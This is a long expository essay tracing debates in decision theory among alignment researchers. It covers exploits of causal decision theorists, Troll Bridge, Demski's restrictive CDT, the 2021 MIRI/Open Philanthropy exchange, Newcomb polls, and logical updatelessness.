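Oesterheld had been working on a similar idea with his doctoral adviser, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Their paper *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a seller with two boxes. A buyer may take one box for $1 or take neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate.

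Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 25% chance that it contains the money:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent therefore buys nothing. A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would take box 1 or box 2, and let p₀ be its probability that she predicted it would take neither. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to be full. For that box, the agent calculates:

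0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, or more

So the agent buys a box and loses 25 cents on average. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The seller's predictions don't need to be much better than chance. If she is right 60% of the time and puts $2.25 in a box instead of $3, the buyer loses 10 cents on average, but a CDT agent still expects to gain at least 12.5 cents. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that tries to predict its human opponents at rock-paper-scissors. Over about 2.2 million rounds up to October 2020, its wins reportedly exceeded its losses by 61%.

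They add a step to make the loss certain. On Monday the buyer knows that the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. The seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. On Monday a CDT agent treats its Tuesday purchase like any other future event and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so it pays the 20 cents. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers. Any agent that expects to follow CDT on Tuesday will pay on Monday, even if it follows EDT until then.

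Unlike Demski's recipe, this example needs a predictor and doesn't show that every gap between the two expectations can be exploited. But it makes no assumptions about bets that leave the agent's choice unchanged. If it seems unfair that the seller knows more than the buyer, someone else can make the predictions and fill the boxes without the seller ever looking inside.

### How causal decision theorists can reply

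An agent that tossed a coin the seller couldn't predict would find the money at least half the time and make a profit. But standard CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin, so some agents that follow it never toss one. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. A deterministic program whose source code the seller has read may be unable to surprise her, and Oesterheld and Conitzer want a decision theory that such a program can use.

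Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that the example misapplies CDT. The calculation uses the agent's beliefs from before it starts deliberating, but his preferred version of CDT requires an act to still look best at the moment of choice. An agent about to buy box 1 knows that box 1 is probably empty, so it can't rationally settle on box 1, and the same goes for box 2. Nor can it settle on buying nothing, since both boxes would then probably be full. It should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't predict what the agent will eventually choose, the agent makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent, which gets nothing.

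If she can foresee this, then no choice is stable, and neither is indecision. Schwarz suggests that the norms of rationality may then not determine what she should do. An agent that expects to do something stupid on Tuesday might reasonably pay 20 cents on Monday to prevent it. This is a fair defence of the payment, but it doesn't settle what a fully predictable program should do about the boxes.

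Schwarz's approach does better against another sequence of bets, which Ahmed devised. You can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing costs you $1 if a predictor predicted that you would press, and gains you $1 if she predicted that you wouldn't. Afterwards you can bet on the predictor, winning 50 cents if she was right and losing $1.50 if she was wrong. Someone who presses and then bets loses 50 cents either way. Ahmed argued that CDT recommends pressing and then betting to anyone who initially thinks the predictor probably predicted a press.

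In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz finds three states in which the agent has no reason to change its mind: being sure it will press the button, which leads to −$0.50; being evenly undecided, which is worth $0; and being sure it won't press, which leads to +$0.50. If CDT tells agents to settle in the best stable state, they leave the button alone and win the bet. Versions of CDT that allow any stable state may permit the loss, and Schwarz counts this as a reason to reject them.

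Schwarz finds a case by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow harder. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put $0 in the box she expects you to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the third. If you expect to keep your box, the next one holds $100, so swapping would gain you $40. If you expect to swap, your own box holds the debt and the next holds nothing, so swapping is still better by $40. If you follow CDT, you therefore swap whichever box you took, and against a perfect predictor you always lose $60. Schwarz gives the same reply that two-boxers give in Newcomb's problem, that the predictor gave the CDT agent worse boxes because she foresaw that it would swap.

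Another reply is to change CDT. An agent could follow the plan it would have committed itself to on Monday, and so keep its 20 cents, but this doesn't help if the seller makes only the Tuesday offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about an agent that holds a range of probabilities and judges each act by the least favorable one. Such an agent could think that either box might well be empty and buy neither, yet still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that in a similar case by the philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, CDT rejects the safe option only if the agent is indifferent to risk. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that their buyer is indifferent to risk.

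A causal decision theorist can decline the boxes in any of these ways, but each requires a more specific theory than "choose the act with the best causal effects". Oesterheld and Conitzer's example succeeds against standard CDT, its intended target.

### A game in which EDT earns less

Supporters of EDT can't conclude that their theory always earns more. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game between a player and a demon. The player sees a coin land and announces "up" or "down". The demon hears the announcement but can't see the coin, and has to guess how it landed. Before the toss, the demon has predicted, almost perfectly, what the player will announce on heads and on tails. If the announcement gives no useful information, or is one that the demon didn't expect, the demon guesses at random. The player's payoffs are:

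| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone should say "up". On tails, an EDT agent reasons that if it says "up", the demon will have predicted "up" for both sides of the coin and will guess at random, so "up" is worth the average of 40 and 28, which is 34. If it says "down", the demon will have predicted that and will correctly guess tails, so "down" is worth 44. The agent therefore says "down". But the demon can now infer the coin's result from what the agent says, so the agent gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

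Gallow's version of CDT gives equal weight to the possible predictions. For tails, its totals are 34 + 40 = 74 for "up" and 22 + 44 = 66 for "down", so the agent says "up" on tails as well as heads. The demon therefore learns nothing from what the agent says, and the agent averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

This result doesn't favor CDT in general, because some other versions of it choose "down" on tails, as EDT does. Even Gallow's version does better partly by luck, since the EDT agent would earn more if the 400 were less than 60, and neither agent considers that number when deciding what to say on tails. Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT can't coherently argue for it on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer. An agent that chose its whole policy before the toss would compare 127 with 42 and always say "up", so here, as in XOR blackmail, the EDT agent loses by updating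 on what it sees.

Wells had earlier described a game in which an EDT agent pays to limit its later choices because it disagrees with what it would otherwise do. Ahmed thought the comparison unfair, since EDT and CDT agents expect their later selves to act differently and so don't face the same first choice. Weatherson answers that the two agents don't have the same beliefs in Newcomb's problem either, and designed the coin game so that this objection doesn't arise. Demski's recipe doesn't compare what different agents earn, so none of this refutes it. But his argument has to rest on the disagreement between one agent's own valuations, not on a claim that EDT agents generally end up richer.

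### Two theories of what counterfactuals are

Demski now had two results that seemed to conflict. The Dutch book implied that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones. Troll Bridge implied that an agent shouldn't choose by conditional expectations, since an agent that does so convinces itself not to cross the bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, published in April 2021, he proposed accepting both results. The two kinds of expectation should be equal, he argued, but the agent shouldn't calculate the counterfactual ones from the conditional ones.

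The proposal combines two accounts of counterfactuals. Demski called the idea behind EDT the *inferential theory*. On this theory, an agent predicts what an act would lead to by adding the act to what it knows, either by updating on it or by taking it as an axiom. Demski thought that almost any version of the theory would fail at Troll Bridge, because an agent that has proved that crossing the bridge leads to an explosion must expect one when it supposes that it crosses.

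The *subjective theory* came from Eisenstat, who had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT. Demski had long resisted that conclusion because it seemed to need an account of logical causality, which nobody had. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think one was necessary. Probability theory sets a few rules that any coherent set of beliefs must obey, such as P(not A) = 1 − P(A), and leaves the rest to the individual. Similarly, on the subjective theory, there may be no correct procedure for finding counterfactuals, and theorists should look for the rules that separate rational counterfactual beliefs from irrational ones.

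In the comments, Demski distinguished these counterfactuals from the ones in ordinary speech. He thought that someone who says "If it had rained, we would not have come" is usually reporting a conditional probability from an earlier state of belief, before they knew they had come. An agent, by contrast, needs counterfactuals to put a value on each act, including acts it already knows it won't take.

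The least demanding version of the subjective theory is what Demski called *permissive CDT*. The agent's language includes a basic expression C(A|B), meaning roughly that A would be true if B were. The expression isn't defined in terms of anything else, and the main rule for it is:

If C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true.

Under this rule, experience can refute a counterfactual. If the agent believes that pressing a button would turn on a light, it can press the button and see. Further rules are allowed if they still permit a rational agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent has no chicken rule and is not forced to explore, since an agent that tried everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world. It always takes the act with the best counterfactual expectation, and it experiments only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh what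 it loses by experimenting.

Permissive CDT crosses the bridge easily, because the agent can prove that crossing is bad without having a low counterfactual expectation for crossing. But it also permits expectations that a bookmaker can exploit, so Demski rejected it. Eisenstat had favoured something like it for a time but came to agree with Demski.

### Crossing without trusting the proof

*Restrictive CDT*, the version Demski wanted, adds rules that make the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations approach each other as it learns, at least where it gets good feedback. But the rules must let the two differ at times, because otherwise a proof about the bridge would affect both.

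He illustrated the idea with an agent that happens to assign crossing a value of +10 and staying a value of 0, both counterfactually and conditionally. No bookmaker can exploit it, because the two kinds of expectation agree. The Troll Bridge argument then breaks down as follows:

1. Suppose, as the argument does, that the agent has proved that crossing yields −10.
2. Its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10.
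3. Its counterfactual expectation can stay at +10, because no rule ties it to the proof.
4. The agent chooses by its counterfactual expectation, so it crosses. It does so because crossing looks good, which isn't a dumb reason, and the troll leaves the bridge alone.
5. So the existence of the proof would not make its conclusion true, and Löb's theorem gives the agent no reason to believe that such a proof exists.

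Since the argument fails, nothing actually lowers the agent's conditional expectation, so it also stays at +10. The two values differ only under a supposition that never comes true.

The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent's two expectations differ. Demski thought this would spoil the problem, because the troll would be punishing every agent that doesn't decide as EDT does, and EDT agents don't cross. No agent could get over the bridge, so refusing to cross would no longer look like a mistake.

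Unlike the earlier market with a rich trader, this solution still has the agent give probability 1 to whatever it proves. Demski wanted to keep this feature because, if the link between proof and belief is loose, tightening it improves the agent's beliefs but worsens its choices, and he could see no principled point at which to stop tightening it. He didn't claim that every capable agent must treat proofs this way, and said he found it quite plausible that learning methods that don't would cope with problems like Troll Bridge, without showing anyone what the correct reasoning is.

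### A belief that experience never corrects

The example showed that the two expectations can agree, but Demski also needed a reason why they would. Experience might bring them together, since an agent that tries an act sees what it leads to. He tested this idea on a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box, and either $10 or nothing in the large one.

The agent has a market in counterfactuals, like the one in logical induction. Traders with most of the money bet according to a *physical* hypothesis, which treats the contents of the large box as independent of the agent's choice. If p is the probability that the agent takes one box, then under this hypothesis taking one box is worth 10p and taking both is worth 10p + 1. A few traders bet according to a *logical* hypothesis, under which taking one box is worth 10 and taking both is worth 1.

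When the agent is sure that it will take both boxes, p is zero and both hypotheses value that act at 1. The act therefore can't tell the agent which hypothesis is right. Suppose instead that the market can't tell which act is coming, so that p is 0.5, and that the agent then takes one box and gets $10:

| | Physical hypothesis | Logical hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| One box, before the choice | 5 | 10 |
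| Both boxes, before the choice | 6 | 1 |
| One box, after the agent takes it | 10 | 10 |
| Both boxes, after the agent takes one | 11 | 1 |

The logical hypothesis gave the right value for the act that the agent took, but its traders only break even. If the agent takes one box, they win their bet on that act, whose price rises from 5 to 10. They also bet that taking both boxes would have paid only 1. The agent now knows that the large box was full, and most of the market still treats the contents as independent of the act, so the price of the two-box counterfactual rises from 6 to 11. A trader who bought one share in one-boxing and sold one in two-boxing gains 5 on the first and loses 5 on the second. If the agent takes both boxes, the gain and loss are reversed. Nobody will ever observe what the untaken act would have paid, so the price of 11 may never be corrected.

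Conditional bets don't have this defect, because the market refunds them if the condition turns out false. The logical traders would win 5 on whichever act the agent took and get their money back on the other. Over many rounds they would come to dominate the market, and the agent would learn to take one box.

Demski left open whether a cleverer trader could profit under permissive CDT. Eisenstat had at one point defended the agent's stubbornness. The agent takes one box only as an experiment, so it might reasonably suspect that the predictor rewards experiments and would leave the box empty if the agent ever took one box for the money. More experiments could never rule this out. Demski agreed, but he didn't think this justified a way of learning that favours the physical hypothesis for ever in the ordinary problem. He thought an agent should be able to learn that a $10 bill is worth more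 than a $5 bill by taking each and seeing what it gets.

### The missing construction

Restrictive CDT therefore needed rules strong enough to correct the physical hypothesis but too weak to support the troll's argument. The two options were to find further axioms for C(A|B) or to replace the basic counterfactuals with a new kind of conditional bet.

In ordinary probability theory, a bet on a safe crossing, conditional on crossing, combines a bet that the agent crosses and the bridge holds with a side bet that returns the stake if the agent doesn't cross. If the agent proves that crossing leads to an explosion, the first bet becomes worthless and the conditional probability of a safe crossing drops to zero. Demski wanted a contract that pays out and refunds in the same circumstances but that traders buy and sell as a single item, so that a proof wouldn't force its price down. The price could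 stay high as long as no crossing ended badly.

He called this a radical departure from the usual formula, P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Philosophers sometimes abandon the formula when P(B) is zero, but he knew of none who rejected it when P(B) is positive. The agent would probably need the chicken rule again, because a market that refunds every bet on an untaken act can't give a usable value for an act with probability zero. Demski thought the agent could still cross the bridge, since it might cross for a good reason, namely that the contract's price was high.

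He had not constructed either version. He wrote that he had regarded the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled" for about a year, if some mathematics worked out, but had "not yet concretely constructed any way out". When the first remark impressed a reader, he said he should have put it more modestly, though he remained fairly confident that some version of the mathematics would work. Another reader later offered a theory with many of the properties he wanted, but hadn't fully formalised it. That reader said that whether it recommended taking one box depended on how one set up the problem.

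Even a finished restrictive CDT would update on what it observes, so it couldn't handle the counterfactual mugging. Demski listed its behaviour in XOR blackmail as an open question. He thought that if the proposal worked, two large problems would remain in decision theory: how to be updateless about logical facts, and how several agents should reason about one another. He had doubts about logical updatelessness and suspected it might make the multi-agent problem harder.

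## 2020–2021: what individual researchers said they believed

In these years, alignment researchers who thought CDT was wrong disagreed about what should replace it. A few defended EDT, but others accepted many of its answers and rejected its method, so Demski's betting argument doesn't show a general shift toward EDT.

The *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, which Bensinger posted in August 2021, is the fullest record of what each researcher thought. In it, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, both philosophers by training, question Demski and Garrabrant.

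### Three questions instead of one

Carlsmith asked for a case in which FDT and an updateless version of EDT lead to different choices. He had been treating FDT as roughly CDT applied to whole policies. Demski offered Troll Bridge, where he expected EDT to fail and many versions of FDT to succeed. Garrabrant remarked that the field was so small that whatever Demski said was the "standard view".

Garrabrant thought EDT was "obviously philosophically correct" in the way that Bayesian probability is. But he also thought CDT's structure might suit real agents better, because they all fall short of the ideal and one that naively pretends otherwise is heading for catastrophe. He hoped that successors to two newer mathematical frameworks, Cartesian frames and factored sets, would remove the need to choose between the theories.

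He suggested sorting decision theories by their answers to three separate questions:

| Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| What am I? | A physical object | An algorithm, wherever it runs |
| How do I work out what an option leads to? | By conditionals, as in EDT | By counterfactuals, as in CDT |
| What information do I use? | Everything I have learned | Only a prior (updateless) |

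Garrabrant thought the FDT paper was mostly about the question of what the agent is, "because that is the one people are being stupid about". He saw a consensus around MIRI and LessWrong in favour of updatelessness on the question of information. He called the choice between conditionals and counterfactuals more controversial, and suspected that this choice might stop making sense once an agent identified with its algorithm in the right way. His partial view was that an ideal reasoner would be an updateless algorithm that uses EDT.

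Demski thought the first row ran two ideas together. An agent can't change its whole algorithm, so it makes little sense for it to compare algorithms, but it does control its policy. He divided the row into three positions:

- I am one instance, and I evaluate what that instance does.
- I am all my instances, and I evaluate an act as if all of them will perform it.
- I am my policy, and I evaluate complete policies.

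Someone who identifies with all their instances will take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem but may be baffled when the boxes are transparent, because the predictor then responds to what the player *would* do on seeing a full box. Demski thought many people on LessWrong had once been in this position. Carlsmith then wondered whether choosing policies differed from being updateless. Demski used the counterfactual mugging to explain the difference. After seeing the coin land heads, an agent can compare whole policies but still count only the branch in which paying loses $100.

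Demski believed that almost everyone who had thought hard about the subject agreed that you control the policy of agents sufficiently like you. He called the other two questions "live debates". He considered it reasonable to think that updatelessness was doomed, and had at times thought so himself.

The participants didn't quite agree on what "FDT" meant. Demski used it for MIRI-style theories whether or not they update, so it included TDT. Bensinger said it was meant to cover only updateless theories that identify the agent with its algorithm, whether they use conditionals or counterfactuals. On either usage, endorsing FDT in 2021 didn't mean taking a side between CDT and EDT. Bensinger added that people around MIRI might sort ten decision algorithms into about eight theories where a philosopher would see two, which makes it risky to count supporters by label.

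Agreement about the algorithm may also have been shallower than it looked. A reader later pointed out that if you follow EDT, you can think of yourself as a single physical object and still cooperate with your copy, because your cooperating is good evidence that the copy will too.

Beckstead questioned the phrase "sufficiently like you" and asked how many extra votes a candidate gets when you decide to vote for her. Demski gave what he called the EDT answer, which is to look at how strongly your decision correlates with other people's and then ask how the correlation changes if you forget some of what you know. He said it usually goes up a lot. He didn't think this would often change how he voted, since very few voters reason this way and he should treat himself as one of that small group.

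A reader proposed a toy election to show where the extra votes come from. There are ten voters. Either each has a 60% chance of favouring the first candidate or each has a 40% chance, and the two cases are equally likely. Suppose you are one of the ten and know nothing special about yourself. If you vote for her, you should think the friendlier electorate is 60% likely and expect her to get 9 × (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 4.68 of the other nine votes. If you vote against her, you should expect 4.32. Voting for her therefore raises the number of other votes you should expect her to get by about a third of a vote. But if you knew your own leanings before you decided, you would already have adjusted your estimate of the electorate, and you would learn nothing more from your vote. This is the tickle defence again, and it explains why Demski wanted to forget things first.

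### Taylor's alternatives

Jessica Taylor had proposed in 2020 that agents should do without logical counterfactuals altogether, and described two ways to manage it.

*Counterfactual nonrealism* is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if a deterministic agent had acted differently. The agent can still work out what follows if it takes each action, because it doesn't yet know which it will take, and choose the one with the best guaranteed result. Such an agent resembles the proof-based agents and has the same problems. Taylor accepted that it would probably need a chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge would then be a problem for it.

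Under *policy-dependent source code*, an agent that imagines acting differently also imagines having different code. If its program in fact goes left, then to consider going right it supposes that its programmers wrote a different program. That means something different caused them to write it, and so on back to different random events, initial conditions or even laws of physics. This involves no logical contradiction, because a different program can return a different output. Schwarz had asked FDT's defenders why they insisted on supposing something impossible, and Taylor's proposal avoids doing so. It also avoids the problem of spurious proofs. Such a proof starts from "my code is A, and A goes left", but an agent that went right would conclude that its code wasn't A, so the proof has no bearing on what going right would lead to.

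Demski doubted that imagining such worlds would lead to good decisions. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times and learned that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 5. A program that goes right after all this experience is strange, and perhaps it mostly exists in worlds where the rewards are different and going right gives 100. The agent would then go right in order to be the program that gets 100. Demski sketched a version in which the agent keeps doing this about one turn in ten forever, though he admitted he was reasoning loosely.

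Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are even stranger. If an agent built to maximise some quantity goes left because left is best, then to use a logical counterfactual it must suppose that the same calculation came out "right". She thought it much easier to imagine that the agent maximises something else, or isn't a pure maximiser. She acknowledged the resemblance to the smoking lesion, and expected her proposal to have a lot in common with EDT, since both treat the kind of agent you are as depending on your policy. Demski then found the idea more plausible but still expected his objection to defeat it. Taylor said that her theory wasn't worked out, but she thought it had an advantage over logical counterfactuals, because their incoherence is a known obstacle to ever working them out.

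Demski opened this exchange by saying that he too had recently moved somewhat away from nonrealism. He was becoming more willing to give an agent its own counterfactual beliefs, as he did the following year in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. There he was surprised that Taylor treated nonrealism as a single view, because he saw it as a combination of the subjective theory, which he had come to accept, and the inferential theory, which he thought was probably wrong.

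Eisenstat moved in the opposite direction. By Demski's account, he gave up permissive CDT because of the betting argument. Demski had dropped some of his resistance to CDT and Eisenstat had accepted a constraint borrowed from EDT, so their views ended up close together. "Towards EDT" is a poor description of Demski's change and a fairly good one of Eisenstat's, although the evidence for Eisenstat's change is a few sentences by Demski, who won the argument.

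### Christiano, Carlsmith and Soares

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper on FairBot, had already defended EDT in September 2018 in *EDT vs CDT* (Christiano, 2018). Eleven days later, in *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) discussed an argument for CDT that he had left out of the first piece, which is that EDT can require an agent to condition on something impossible.

Christiano described other people's opinions in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, part of which appears in the *Christiano decision theory excerpt*. Like Garrabrant, he separated updatelessness from the choice between causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT). He thought that people in the San Francisco Bay Area perhaps leaned towards EDT and philosophers towards CDT, but that everyone was fairly uncertain. He counted Yudkowsky as updateless and on the causal side.

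Christiano thought disagreement about updatelessness was mostly verbal. A philosopher who thinks it right not to pay the driver the $100 can agree that it would be better to be someone who pays, and can advise an engineer to build a machine that pays. Christiano's own rule of thumb was to count, when making a decision, the consequences of other people having believed he would decide that way. Someone tempted to reveal a secret, for instance, would take into account that nobody would have told it to a person known to reveal secrets. He had expected this rule to break down under closer analysis, but found that it held up better the further he looked.

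Carlsmith published a long essay on these questions in the same month as the exchange. His main case against CDT is the prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, with Lewis's prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. He puts the copies far apart in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard. Whatever one copy writes also appears on the other's board, because the other copy writes the same thing. Carlsmith says that you control what your copy does in every sense that matters, and that defecting is "totally crazy".

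Carlsmith was confident that CDT was wrong. Like Soares and Fallenstein, he objected that it relies on payoffs the copies can never get. But he was unsure which theory was right. He thought EDT was more attractive than many philosophers allow and that some of the usual counterexamples to it fail, but he didn't conclude that it was correct. He suspected that an agent following any attractive version of EDT would have to choose policies from a standpoint that leaves out some of what it knows, and it was very unclear to him which standpoint that should be.

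Soares later sent Carlsmith notes on the essay, and they published the notes with their further replies. Soares thought the case of the copies was enough to refute CDT, but he disliked the talk of controlling someone far away. In his view, if two people in a room see that they are playing a simple coordination game and both work out the same answer, neither controls the other, because the same short calculation determines what each does. He thought a predictor usually needs to reproduce only this small part of a person, so it can predict that you will take one box even if it can't predict what you would draw on a whiteboard.

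Soares also rejected MacAskill's charge that agents who follow theories like FDT turn down guaranteed payoffs. He argued that when the hitchhiker is at the cash machine, "I am in town and I don't pay" never happens if the driver reasoned correctly, so the agent isn't giving up a real payoff. Soares believed he had a proof that this also settles cases where the predictor is imperfect. Any such problem can be split into the case where the predictor reasoned correctly and the case where it didn't, and the rival theories all agree on how to combine the two. For example, a driver who reasons correctly 95% of the time and otherwise guesses at random is right 97.5% of the time. Everyone agrees that the hitchhiker shouldn't pay a driver who guessed, so the theories disagree only about the driver who reasoned correctly.

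Carlsmith asked why someone already standing in town couldn't say, "If I don't pay, then he must have got me wrong, so I'm in the case where not paying is fine." Soares answered that this treats the driver's accuracy as something the agent controls. When Carlsmith suggested that a critic might call Soares's own counterfactuals flatly false, Soares agreed that this was a fair objection to his position, unlike the charge about guaranteed payoffs. The objection does seem fair, and answering it would require an account of logical counterfactuals, which FDT still lacked. Soares shows no sign in these notes of moving towards EDT.

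### Cooperating with strangers out of reach

Another group of researchers had been working from evidential decision theory all along. Oesterheld and Treutlein did much of this work at the Foundational Research Institute. Its most ambitious idea is *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which Oesterheld set out in 2017.

If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents who reason much as you do but are too far away to affect you or be affected by you. They may want quite different things from you. If you decide to give some weight to what they want, that is evidence that they will do the same for you.

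Suppose you can spend your resources on your own goals, which is worth 10 to you, or on a compromise worth 6 to you and 6 to a distant stranger, who has the same choice in reverse. Under CDT, you compare only 10 with 6 and ignore the stranger's choice. Under EDT, if the stranger is certain to choose as you do, you compare 10 with 6 + 6 = 12 and compromise. If the stranger might choose differently, compromising is better only if it raises the probability that the stranger compromises by more than about 67 percentage points, since 6 × 2/3 makes up for the 4 you gave up. The size of the world matters because a larger world can contain more such strangers. If a thousand of them could each do you the same favour, raising each one's probability of compromising by less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

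The argument works only if the agent's decision theory counts such evidence, or if the agent is unsure which of the many similar agents it is. The tickle defence is another objection, since an agent who knows its own inclinations well may learn nothing about the strangers from acting on them. A supporter can answer, as Demski did about voting, that the agent should decide as though it knew less, but then the argument depends on updatelessness as well as EDT.

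Christiano reached a related conclusion with a less exotic argument. He favoured being fairly nice to those whose values he didn't share, partly because he could have been in their position and they in his.

### What the polls asked

Statements like these show what perhaps ten people were willing to write at a given time, but not what share of researchers held each view. People who post about decision theory are unusual even at MIRI, and those who quietly changed their minds or lost interest left no record. A poll repeated over the years would be better evidence, but the existing polls are about Newcomb's problem.

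*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* compares LessWrong's 2012 user survey with the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers. The philosophers were asked "one box or two boxes?" and could "accept or lean toward" either answer. LessWrong users could also answer that they weren't sure or didn't understand the question.

| Who answered | Number | One box | Two boxes | Other or no answer |
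|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong users | 1,183 | 61.4% | 6.6% | 32.0% |
| Philosophy undergraduates | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% | 65.4% |
| Philosophy faculty | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% |
| Decision theory specialists | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% | 12.9% |

In another poll on the forum, most respondents put their confidence in one-boxing at 99% or more. In the 2013 survey, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a later post about training a language model, takes this figure from a benchmark question.

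According to the post on the 2012 figures, better arguments probably don't explain the whole gap. Nearly everything on LessWrong about decision theory had either argued for one-boxing or assumed it, and users rarely saw a good case for two-boxing. Oesterheld and Treutlein collected every poll on Newcomb's problem they could find. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* reports that professional philosophers mostly favoured two-boxing, most other groups leaned towards one-boxing, and the largest samples were the most evenly split. A commenter there complained that many people hear the question as "do you think you can fool the predictor?" Another replied that this can't explain the specialists' answers, because specialists fully understand that they can't fool it.

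More philosophers still favored two-boxing than one-boxing in Newcomb's problem in 2020, but *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* notes that respondents could now endorse more than one answer, so the 2009 and 2020 figures aren't directly comparable.

What people would do also doesn't always match the theory they believe. *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem* describes someone who gives theories that favour one-boxing only a 1 in 10 chance of being right. With the usual prizes, this person faces a 10% chance that one-boxing is better by about $1,000,000 and a 90% chance that two-boxing is better by $1,000. They may well take one box, even though they believe the best theory says to take two. If the large prize were only twice the small one, they would take both.

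EDT, TDT, UDT and FDT all recommend one-boxing in the standard Newcomb's problem, so even a perfect poll on this question couldn't measure a move towards EDT. LessWrong's large one-boxing majority in 2012 is what one would expect whether its users reasoned by conditionals or by logical counterfactuals, and none of these surveys included a question about which they used.

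## 2022–2026: doubts about updatelessness and new attempts at logical causality

Demski's betting argument concerns how an agent should value an act given its beliefs, but leaves open which beliefs it should use. An EDT agent that updates on everything it learns still pays the XOR blackmailer and refuses the counterfactual mugger, so many researchers drawn to EDT wanted an updateless version. From 2022 on, much of the discussion was about what updatelessness could mean for an agent that also learns mathematics, which brought logical counterfactuals back into the debate.

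### A mugging with a digit of pi

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024), Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the subject, replaces the mugger's coin with the trillionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid had it been even. Before you calculate the digit, being someone who pays is worth

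0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450

Now suppose you calculate the digit and it is even. Unlike a coin flip, the digit could not have come out differently. To pay anyway, you would have to be *logically updateless*, which means ignoring some mathematical facts you have already worked out when you choose. An agent using Dai's UDT 1.0 or 1.1 ignores its observations but uses all the mathematics it knows, so it refuses to pay once it knows the digit.

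Logical induction had raised hopes of fixing this. *Universal Inductors*, written soon after the 2016 paper, called a logically updateless version of Dai's theory the most promising approach to decision theory. But *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reported that one such agent was updateless only about which logical theory it was in. The mugging requires an agent to be updateless about the results of computations, and this one wasn't.

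*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* restates the difficulty with two inductors. The agent can take $5 or $10 and knows the value of a bit, b. A predictor has far more computing power but does not know b. The agent gets a large reward if b is 1 and the predictor expects it to take the $5 when b is 0. An agent that sees b is 0 has no reason to take the $5, so it takes the $10 and forfeits the reward it could have had if b were 1.

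*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* proposes a substitute for updatelessness, in which the agent asks what it would have earned with a different strategy. The agent needs a logical counterfactual to answer that question, so the proposal assumes a solution to another open problem.

### Which part of a computation to change

Omega also has trouble predicting what you would do if a digit of pi were different, as Soto explained in a 2023 draft report. With a real coin, Omega can run your program on the input "heads" and see what you do. But suppose the digit is odd, and Omega tells a simulated copy of you that the digit is even. The copy may calculate the digit, get an odd number, and conclude that it is in a simulation. To prevent this, Omega would have to alter the copy's reasoning so that the calculation came out even.

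Soto objects that no principled rule determines which part of the reasoning to alter. If Omega changes only the last step, the copy's earlier reasoning no longer supports its answer. If Omega changes earlier steps, it may change other conclusions that depend on them, and a copy with enough false conclusions is a poor guide to what you would do.

*Why are counterfactuals elusive?* (Soto, 2023) traced the same difficulty in ordinary counterfactuals. A counterfactual is well defined when it replaces one chunk of atoms with another and physics determines what happens next. But people usually want to change something more abstract, such as a decision, and someone must then specify which atoms make up the decision. Soto came to think that the answer depends on how the observer divides up the world. This is similar to MacAskill's objection that no fact about two calculators determines whether they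 run the same algorithm.

In 2020, Taylor proposed that an agent could avoid altering its reasoning by imagining that it had different source code. She has since written that this idea works less well than she had thought.

### Racing to commit

Soto doubted that agents should be logically updateless, even if someone found a way to make them so. His reason was the *commitment race*, which he explained with the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A cautious driver might plan to swerve only if the other goes straight, but an opponent who knows this will go straight. The opponent can't exploit a driver who has already irrevocably committed to going straight, so there is an advantage in committing first.

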